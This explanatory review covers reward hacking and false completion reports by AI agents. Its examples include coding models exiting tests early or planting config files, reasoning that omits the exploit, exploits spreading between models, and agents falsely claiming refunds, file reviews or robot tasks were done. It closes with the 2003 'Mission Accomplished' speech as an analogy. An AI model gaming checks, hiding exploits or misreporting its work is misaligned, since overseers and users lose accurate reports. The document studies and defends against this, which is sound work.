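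The training method compares several responses to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In some runs there were 32 responses per problem. If 31 of them were honest failures and one exited early, the average reward would be 1.125, and the early exit would score almost 4 points above it. On hard problems, a single early exit can easily be the only response with an above-average reward.

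The researchers used the strict grader only for auditing, not for the reward. It runs the submission in a separate process without pytest, calls the required function directly and compares the returned value with the right answer. A submission can still end its own process early, but the grader keeps running outside it and counts the missing value as a failure.

The strict grader also blocks the other two exploits, because it compares answers as plain text and never loads the configuration file. But it doesn't stop a program from listing the expected answers to the test inputs, which is mainly how the Qwen models passed some problems under it.

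Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed exploit only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the leaky grader and failed the strict one. They checked 400 of these labels by hand and found all of them correct, though this check can't measure how many exploits the rule missed.

### What the models knew beforehand

Before reinforcement learning began, Hu and colleagues gave these models knowledge of early exit in one of two ways, so none of them had to discover it.

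In some runs, the prompt described all three exploits. Its five versions ranged from a request to use them to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would. In the other runs, the models first trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents built around seven facts, including that ending a program early to avoid failing tests is misaligned behaviour. They then went through ordinary instruction training, and the prompt for the coding problems didn't mention exploits.

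The set-up closely follows earlier work, including *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), which used the same three exploits. Its results suggest that the supplied knowledge matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries at least once. Before reinforcement learning, models that had read such documents used the exploits very rarely, and the original models never used them.

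Two models in the Olmo family learned to exploit the tests after reading the documents. Two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did not, but they did learn to when the prompt described the exploits.

### What they learned, and what their reasoning left out

All four of Hu and colleagues' models learned to use the exploits when the prompt described them. Their pass rate rose under the leaky grader and stayed near zero under the strict one, and most of the exploits were early exits. Prompts that forbade exploits delayed their use and reduced it modestly.

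The models that learned from documents differed more from each other. Each had to explain its reasoning before writing its program, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether that reasoning revealed the exploit.

| Model | Favoured exploit | Reasoning left the exploit out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Early exit | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early exit | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Early exit, adopted later and used less often | 28.8% |
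| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Configuration file | 29.3% |

Gemma's submissions usually contained only the instruction to stop, and the reasoning above them gave no hint of it. The percentages for Gemma and Llama are less certain than they look, because a person checked the judge's labels only for the larger Qwen model, agreeing with the judge on 93% of 150 cases.

The omission also seems to depend on how the model was trained. When the prompt described the exploits, Gemma's reasoning acknowledged them at least 88% of the time, even when the prompt forbade them. One possible cause is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which only the document-trained runs included. In a few runs, Golechha and colleagues found that with a larger penalty, the reasoning more often described an honest solution while the program that followed it cheated.

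### How the exploit spread to other models

Hu and colleagues then tested whether models without this training would copy the exploits. They gave each of 14 models several submissions to other problems, with a note that these had passed the grader, and asked it to solve a new problem. The submissions came from either the trained Gemma model, which mainly exited early, or the larger Qwen model, which mainly added the configuration file.

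The table gives the share of new submissions that were confirmed exploits when a model saw five examples. The middle column uses early exits that Gemini 3.1 Pro had rewritten.

| Model shown the examples | Gemma's early exits | Rewritten early exits | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.0% | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.2% | 41.1% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3% | 50.9% | 72.0% |
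| Qwen3-235B | 12.1% | 66.9% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% |

Rates of copying Gemma's early exits ranged from near zero for GPT-5.5 to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More examples didn't reliably increase copying. Gemini's rate was 21% with three examples and 15% with ten. Most of the smaller open-weight models hardly copied the early exits, but they may not have recognised the trick or been able to carry it out, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good behaviour.

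Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like reusable testing equipment, while a bare instruction to stop looks unrelated to the problem. The prompt's statement that pytest would load any extra files before running the tests may also have helped.

The rewritten early exits came from a six-round chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved hard problems after seeing Gemma's submissions, then a fresh copy of Gemini saw the results, and so on. Over the rounds, the early exit moved into otherwise normal code, more programs included comments justifying it, and the justifications became more persuasive.

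A short calculation shows when an exploit grows along such a chain. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing submissions are exploits, and each model sees $k$ submissions. The chance that it sees exactly one exploit is about $kx$. Let $a$ be the chance that it then produces an exploit itself, and $u$ the chance that a model shown no exploits passes in some other way. The share in the next round is then about

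$$\frac{k\,a}{u}\,x.$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, if the model otherwise passes 80% of the time, the exploit's share falls to 0.625 times its previous value each round and the exploit dies out. If the problems are so hard that the model otherwise passes only 25% of the time, the share doubles each round.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated this factor at 3.4 when the exploits came with justifications and below 1 when they didn't. They also mixed correct solutions into the chain. The formula predicted that the exploit would start to decline when correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. The exploit persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%, which supports the formula, although they tested only four mixtures.

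GPT-5.5's low rates apply only to first attempts. In another test, a model whose first program failed saw the error messages and could try again up to eight times. GPT-5.5 then produced an exploit in about 5% of these cases after seeing five of Gemma's submissions, and in 25% after seeing five of the rewritten ones. Most of these exploits would not have appeared if the test had stopped at the first answer.

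### What code review caught

Hu and colleagues tested code review as a remedy, but in a different setup. The larger Qwen model wrote a plan in words, and another model turned it into a program. About 68% of Qwen's plans called for using the configuration file and only 1% for early exit, so the results are good evidence about reviewing exploits in general but weak evidence about early exit.

In one version, the model that wrote the program also judged whether the program solved the problem or just exploited the grader. This reduced exploits for every model, but most models still produced some.

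A separate reviewer did better and blocked most exploits. However, most reviewers let more exploits through when told that the program had passed all its tests. Those passing results came from the leaky grader and were produced by the exploits themselves.

The best results came from sending the reviewer's objections back for another attempt. Every reviewer then reduced the number of exploits in the final programs, several to zero or nearly zero. But the researchers checked the solutions by hand and confirmed that even these strict reviewers had rejected some programs that solved the problem.

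A reviewer can stop an exploit from spreading without catching every instance of it. At a growth factor of 3.4, the reviewer must accept exploits less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing programs. For example, a reviewer that accepted 90% of the other programs could accept about a quarter of the exploits, and the exploit would still stop spreading.

Other evidence suggests that a model's judgement is a poor substitute for running the code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a language model to judge whether newly written tests would block known exploits. When the researchers ran the tests, 30 of the 61 approvals they could check this way were wrong. The model classed seven vulnerable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

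A strict grader is the better remedy for early exit because it only needs an answer to compare, and doesn't have to detect the trick or judge intent. Hu and colleagues never used their strict grader to set the reward, so they didn't show what the models would have learned from it. Early exit would have earned no extra reward, but listing the expected answers still would have. A strict grader was also easy to build here, because every problem asked for a function that turns one piece of text into another. Tests for a large software project often have to check much more than a returned value.

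### How common early exit is

Models can discover early exit without being told about it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. They didn't describe the exploits or implant any knowledge of them, but they arranged the tasks to encourage exploration. Early exit was one of many tricks the models found.

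Ending the test early wasn't the most common exploit. In the main set of tasks, GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or looked up the expected outputs, and Kimi mostly wrote the expected outputs into its programs. Both models also faked a success status more broadly, by replacing the programs that run commands with dummies that always report success. The researchers had designed the tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but this one did. It didn't become dominant, though they think it might have with longer training.

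Other work from 2026 also points to different exploits:

- In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), most of the confirmed exploits were programs that returned the known test answers without computing them.
- *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training mainly retrieved existing fixes from a project's history or copied working code from elsewhere on the computer.
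- *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) picks out two common exploits in tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, which are finding a hidden solution and reading the tests. It detects only the exploits its designers planted, so it could not have counted early exits.

The largest collection, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), sorts 3,632 successful exploits by three leading models. About 62% were hollow programs that passed the tests without doing any real work, and 29% fabricated the expected output. Early exit has no category of its own, but some cases may be among the hollow programs, since a program that only stops would fit that description. The researchers had told the models to look for exploits, so the figures describe what models can find rather than what they usually do.

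*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists early exit among the known exploits. Nearly every model in the study searched for a leaked solution, but the models could only read files, so they could not submit a program that exited early.

None of these studies measured how often early exit occurs in ordinary training, but together they suggest that it is less common than copying a solution or returning known answers. One likely reason is that early exit works only when the submission can stop the process that grades it, and developers can prevent this once they notice it. A program that returns the known answers, by contrast, can pass even a strict grader.

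## Language-model agents that report a task as done

Many language-model agents can end an episode by telling a person that the work is complete. This is simpler than fooling software, as a coding model does when it exits a test early.

A language-model agent works in a loop. At each step, the model either calls a tool, such as a database query, or sends a message without calling one, which ends its turn. Some systems instead provide a "done" action. The agent therefore decides when the episode ends, whereas in Tetris the game determines when the player has lost. The agent also judges whether the task is complete, and often nobody else checks.

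*False success* is an agent's report that a task is complete when the state of the world shows it is not. KataGo made a related mistake when it passed in games it hadn't yet won, but that mistake was clear from the final score at once. If an agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer may not find out for weeks that it isn't.

### Refunds that never arrived

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a program that plays the customer, and another program then checks whether the final state of the system is correct. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from a public leaderboard.

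Advani sorted the agents' 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, and one such as "I cannot" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Hand labels for 200 messages matched these labels 91.5% of the time.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
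|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures. As a share of all runs, false success came to about 6%.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. This may be why false success was so rare there, since a customer whose phone still doesn't work can object before the conversation ends. But the figure comes from 15 cases in one domain that differs from the others in many ways, and Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference.

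False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps like email, payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had such a record. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success. It is a poor guide to current agents because the models are as old as GPT-4 Turbo.

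Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of these failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, they made an average of 23 calls to the apps before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure. Agents that made false claims had typically read a lot of data without changing anything.

### Judges that trust a confident ending

A company might use a second language model to check the first one's work. Advani tested how well five models could tell false successes from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

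Removing the agent's last message gave the best result, 0.64. Giving that judge the full task specification didn't help. Judges also rated confident messages as more complete than honest admissions of failure, even though every run in this comparison had failed.

On the AppWorld runs, the judges received only a list of actions, and the best score was 0.54. They seemed to treat a long, complicated list as evidence that the task was done.

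A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge, but it raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 runs include 70 false successes, which is close to their share in Advani's data excluding honest and ambiguous failures. If people review the 100 runs that the classifier ranks as most suspicious, they will find about 50 of the false successes and miss about 20.

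Advani also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs. The gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false success is.

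The classifier did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed its output in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

An agent can also misreport how much work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, then compared the agents' reports with records of what the agents had read. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks.

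A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared anywhere in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents opened every file in only 32% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage. In another 27.5%, it did not mention that it had left files unopened, although the instructions had asked how it scoped its review.

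The table shows some of the models. The last three columns are shares of incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
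| All twelve models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok 4.6's reports rarely contained false claims, but they usually left out the files it had skipped. Counting only explicit claims would therefore make the reports look much better than they were.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed full coverage, it missed 58% of them, compared with 32% in runs where it opened every file. It missed 77% in runs where it admitted a gap in coverage, but readers of those reports had a warning.

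These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Robots that finish but do not stop

Agents can also finish a task without noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent sees through a camera and gets no signal that an action has worked. It has between 5 and 40 steps and must end the episode with a report such as "success", "fail" or "closed".

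VIGIL scores each episode on whether the agent reached the goal, and separately on whether it both reached the goal and reported this correctly. Across 20 models, the two scores often differed. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of episodes, but Doubao reached it and reported this correctly in 37% of all episodes, compared with only 17% for InternVL.

InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it ran out of steps without reporting that it was done. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, it earned no points for continuing, so it simply failed to stop. The problem wasn't slow recognition, since in the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied closely, correct reports came on average within two steps of reaching the goal.

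Other models were too quick to report a task as done. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 70% of its episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54% that way. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent might make such a claim because it misjudges the situation or because it uses the report as a default way to end the episode. Their test can't distinguish the two.

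Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, tested more recent models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The agent controls the robot by writing code or calling tools. Its "done" action ends the episode and records whether it believes it has succeeded, and a hidden program checks the result. Each system made 75 attempts:

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
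|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Failed and admitted it | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed and claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed without a claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Share of success claims that were true | 95% | 73% | 73% |

The last row matters most to someone who has only the agent's report. Astra's claims were much more reliable, partly because it succeeded more often and so had fewer failures to misreport. It also reported 70% of its failures, compared with 37% and 29% for the two Opus systems. Astra's rate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 failures, and Astra ran in different software, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model.

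A failure shouldn't count as dishonest if the agent never claimed the task was done. In these three systems, all such failures came from agents that hit a limit on tool calls or time before reporting. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those ended at such a limit.

### Stopping early in long tasks

An agent may stop partway through a long task even though it could have continued. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing length. They measured length by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a successful run, which ranged from 64,000 to 1 million. Five models completed an average of 90% of the individual goals in the shortest tasks and 47% in the longest.

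Liu and colleagues then looked at runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed. In some of these runs, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its tool calls left. Such runs made up 2.4% of the failed submissions in the shortest tasks and 54% in the longest. A limit on tool calls can't explain why these agents stopped early.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, also found that most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped. Only 3% of the agents that stopped early had done no work. The others had started, and they often reported that the case was complete. Agents failed to finish mainly because they couldn't find the sequence of steps the case required, a problem that a larger allowance of actions wouldn't fix.

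An agent can stop early and still report its progress truthfully. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a 2026 test of research tasks in which Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, having written a hypothesis but run no experiments. It described this first stage accurately and said it was stopping and ready for its next instruction. It scored zero, but its message made clear that the research was unfinished.

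*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on command-line tasks that took an average of 89 minutes per run. It reports that agents often ran out of time after partial progress, and that those that chose to stop often hadn't checked their work properly. Newer models do better at such work, but *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 48% of an expanded set of tasks.

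Training an agent to persist can make it work for too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared models trained on example runs of up to 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token model stopped too soon, and the 16,000-token model often kept correcting work that was already good enough. On one text-editing task, the 8,000-token model succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 steps on average, while the 16,000-token model succeeded in three and took 23.

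### Exploit, mistake or lack of effort

Limited effort or memory could explain why an agent leaves files unopened, but not why it claims to have opened them. Smyth and colleagues made sure all the files for each task fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. They also ran six models with and without an instruction to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Delegation made the reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, the delegating agents hid the gap in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

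A model may also misjudge how much effort a task needs. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that can require thousands of moves. Models sometimes gave up because they expected to run out of tokens, even though they had enough. This explained 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 but only 11% by the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that expected to run out overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%.

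The researchers asked for these estimates only after the model had answered, so they don't prove that a wrong estimate caused it to give up. But fine-tuning on correct solutions that contained no such worries cut the behaviour by more than half, so the behaviour didn't reflect a fixed limit on what the model could do. The models gave up openly, so the study helps explain early stopping more than false claims of success.

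Some false reports probably come from mistaken beliefs. Agents on long tasks often replace their history with a summary to save space, and *CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes how this can make a doubtful answer seem settled. In one case, an agent looking for a particular school had found a candidate that matched two clues but contradicted two others. With its full history, it kept searching for 31 more actions. Twelve models summarised the history before those actions, and agents working from ten of the summaries mostly stopped early with a wrong answer. The two fastest submissions came after two actions, from summaries that presented the answer as found or explained away the conflicting clues.

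Chen and colleagues tested whether their agents' bad reports came from trouble moving around. They told the agents when an object was out of reach or the way was blocked, but not whether they had reached the goal. With this information, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal more often and reported nearly all of the extra successes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but it ran out of steps more often, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than a percentage point.

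Researchers need to control the reward to find out whether models can learn to exploit it with false claims. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a short program has a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker could confirm, or it could answer "correct" and earn a reward without any check.

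Let $b$ be the reward for answering "correct", $r$ the reward for a confirmed bug, and $p$ the probability that the model finds a valid input when it tries. On a buggy program, bluffing earns $b$ and an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Honesty therefore pays when

$$pr > b.$$

One coding model started with $p = 0.735$, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. An agent that can finish a job or merely claim to have finished it faces the same choice if its grader accepts the claim.

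The rule predicted the outcomes well. Across two coding models, several versions of a logic task and a set of school maths problems, no run that started with $pr$ above $b$ ended in near-total bluffing. Runs that started well below this threshold generally ended that way. Some runs that started just below it recovered because the models got better at honest attempts during training, which raised $p$. Rewarding honesty too heavily also caused errors. When $pr$ was three times $b$, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

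Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the bluffing models still represented the truth. Before training on one version of the logic task, they fitted a simple classifier that read the right answer from the model's internal activity. In ten models that later collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked true cases above false ones at least 92% of the time. They conclude that the models were bluffing and had not lost the distinction. However, the internal signal had also moved towards the false answer, and with its original cutoff the classifier misread 55% to 98% of the false cases, so the result isn't clean evidence that the models "knew" their answers were wrong.

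False claims of success can also become more common during training when they bring no extra reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that often admitted when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle and trained it 20 separate times, rewarding it for solving puzzles but not for honest reporting. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten admitted a larger share than the starting model, and ten admitted a smaller share.

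These differences often had trivial causes. The admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% when the only change was how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly altered the rounding. So when the reward ignores what a model says about its failures, whether the model stays honest about them may depend largely on chance.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen in commercial models. Graders may reward a convincing report because they can't see whether the work was done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it.

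According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models left file reviews incomplete, they still hid this 94% of the time. Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its safety reports, and has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them.

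The evidence for a learned exploit is strong for small models whose rewards are known. For commercial agents, it depends largely on OpenAI's explanation, because outsiders can't see what reward a false report earned in training.

### Checking the work before the agent stops

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. Without extra checks, the seven models tested solved about 55% of the tasks selected from Terminal-Bench and about 71% of those selected from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the range of average gains, in percentage points, and the total cost relative to running the agent without the check.

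| Method | Terminal-Bench: gain | Cost | SWE-bench: gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | -1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | -0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Refusing to let the agent finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

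Refusing to let an agent finish creates a lot of extra work because the main model has to resume the task without being told what is wrong. This sometimes helps, as when one agent found that its search pattern missed some dates and fixed it. But more work can also spoil a good result. When asked to recheck its work, Kimi K2.7 Code published test files to the live branches of a project, left them there and failed the task.

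A separate reviewer costs less because it can be a cheaper model, and it points out specific faults. In one case, an agent translating an old program had passed all its own checks when the reviewer tried an unusual transaction and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one didn't. The agent fixed the error and passed. Adding more reviewers brought smaller gains: with four instead of one, the agent solved about three percentage points more of the Terminal-Bench tasks, at 1.33 times the total cost.

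Zhang and colleagues recommend separate review over refusing completion, and the Terminal-Bench results support this. On SWE-bench, much of the average gain from review comes from Kimi, which improved by 14 to 21 points. Without Kimi, each of the four kinds of review gains 2 to 5 points on average, while the best version of refusing completion gains almost 7. Refusing completion may therefore be worth its higher cost for the other six models on this kind of task. The study measured only whether the final work was correct, not whether agents that still failed reported this more honestly.

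A reviewer that sees the agent's account might believe it, as Advani's judges did. *StateAct* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for agents that operate computers. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives only the original task and access to the machine. The checker has to find the actual file or database entry that the task was meant to change. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work, up to three times.

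Hiding the agent's account isn't always best, though. In Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, reviewers that saw the full record of the agent's work produced larger gains than those that saw only its changes. Unlike Advani's judges, these reviewers could also run their own tests, which may have protected them from a misleading account.

Written lists of what counts as finished have a mixed record. When Advani gave judges a list of five criteria to check, the best score was 0.576, the same as without the list. A list may work better when a program enforces it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that an agent must submit evidence for each requirement before it can finish. An ordinary program, not a language model, then compares this evidence with a fixed description of the task and a log that the agent can't change.

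*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a system that ignores the agent's claim to have finished and marks a task as done only if a check of the files passes. The check still has to test something meaningful, because with an empty check the system will certify a file that no longer exists.

Some claims are easier to catch because the agent could not have done what it claimed. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for things like a reminder the next morning. With no tools for this and no information about their limits, four small open-weight models falsely reported or promised such actions in 46% of responses, compared with about 4% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

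Telling the small models that they couldn't act once the conversation ended cut these failures nearly in half. This made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because they still promised reminders without using it. Firm instructions to use the tool or decline removed most of the failures, but the models then refused many requests they could have carried out. Automatically checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed more failures with fewer unnecessary refusals, but each flagged reply needed an extra pass.

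## Iraq, 2003: declaring the mission accomplished

On 1 May 2003, President George W. Bush announced from the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln that major combat operations in Iraq had ended. A banner behind him read "Mission Accomplished". About 97% of the American troops who died in the war died after that speech, so people still cite the speech as the classic false report that a job is done.

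The comparison with an agent that reports unfinished work as complete is only partly fair. Bush was right that major combat had ended, and he said that work remained. American leaders had already made a worse mistake by preparing far more seriously for combat than for the occupation, and by cutting forces as soon as combat seemed to be over.

### What Bush announced

In the official White House text, *President Bush Announces Major Combat Operations in Iraq Have Ended* (2003), Bush says that the United States and its allies "have prevailed" in "the battle of Iraq". He then says that the coalition still has to bring order to dangerous parts of the country, find the old regime's leaders, search for chemical and biological weapons, rebuild, and help Iraqis form a government. He adds that the move to democracy will take time and that the coalition will stay until its work is done.

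Despite these warnings, Bush didn't suggest that armed resistance might grow, or say how many troops would stay or for how long. The line "Our mission continues" comes from a passage about al-Qaeda, although it sounds like a warning about Iraq.

The phrase "major combat operations" was deliberate. In the Miller Center's *The 'mission accomplished' moment*, Dan Bartlett, then the White House communications director, recalls that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, asked for specific language about the end of combat because the military wanted to send a signal to stop fighting. Ari Fleischer, the press secretary, says in the same piece that the White House chose the words carefully because it knew that fighting continued, especially in Fallujah.

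The White House itself dropped the qualifier "major" from the title of a background note issued that day, *President Bush Announces Combat Operations in Iraq Have Ended* (2003). Reuters' *USA* (2003), a listing of television footage, is headed "Bush declares Iraq war over". Dawn's *Major Iraq fighting over, says Bush*, a Reuters report from the ship, was more exact. It kept "major" and described the war as "one victory" in a longer campaign. It also predicted that the event would provide powerful pictures for Bush's re-election campaign.

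### Whose mission the banner meant

Six months later, with attacks on American troops continuing, a reporter asked Bush whether he had spoken too soon. Slate quotes him as saying that the ship's crew had put up the sign to say that their own mission was accomplished, and that his staff "weren't that ingenious".

His spokesman, Scott McClellan, had to fill in the details the next day. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan* (2003), he says that people on the ship suggested the banner and asked the White House to help produce it. CBS News reported a White House account that a private vendor made the banner and the crew hung it. A Navy spokesman also told reporters that the idea came from the crew.

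The crew did have something to celebrate. Their ship had been away for almost ten months and had travelled more than 100,000 miles, which was then the longest deployment by a nuclear-powered carrier.

In Bartlett's recollection, the White House played a somewhat larger part. He says that Scott Sforza, a member of his staff who was on the ship, told him that "mission accomplished" was the ship's motto and asked whether he would object to a banner. Bartlett agreed without asking whether it would appear behind the president. Media strategists said afterwards that Sforza's team had placed the banner so that a single shot would capture both Bush and the slogan.

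The former officials don't agree on what the words meant, either:

- Josh Bolten, then a deputy chief of staff, understood the banner as a message for the sailors, but thinks that someone made a bad mistake by letting it into the picture.
- Fleischer calls it a tribute to the crew, but also says that it suited the theme of the speech and that the mission really did seem accomplished at the time.
- Ryan Crocker, a diplomat who had just returned from Baghdad, took the mission to be the removal of Saddam Hussein, and still thinks the claim was correct.

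Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, has taken credit for removing "mission accomplished" from the text of the speech, but Bartlett says that he looked at every draft and that the phrase was never there. If Rumsfeld is right, someone at the White House did intend the phrase to describe the war.

The evidence that the crew suggested the banner is fairly good, but what viewers could tell from the broadcast matters more, and Bush never explained the banner to them. He mentioned the ship's long deployment only towards the end of a speech that was mostly about Iraq and terrorism. By 2008 the White House had more or less conceded that the banner was unclear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fifth anniversary of Mission Accomplished* (2008) quotes a later press secretary, Dana Perino, who said that the banner should have specified the sailors on the ship and that the White House had "paid a price"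 for the omission.

### A war in four phases

The war plan helps explain the announcement. *After Saddam* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the U.S. Army, describes the plan, which Franks presented to Bush in December 2001. The plan set objectives for each phase that his forces had to meet before moving to the next.

| Phase | Objectives |
|---|---|
| I | Gain international support and set up an air route for moving forces |
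| II | Weaken Iraq's position before the ground attack |
| III | Defeat Iraq's forces, and kill, capture or sideline its leaders |
| IV | Leave a representative government that can defend its borders and keep order, with no weapons of mass destruction |

On 1 May, Bush was announcing the end of Phase III. Franks had expected Phase IV to last "years, not months".

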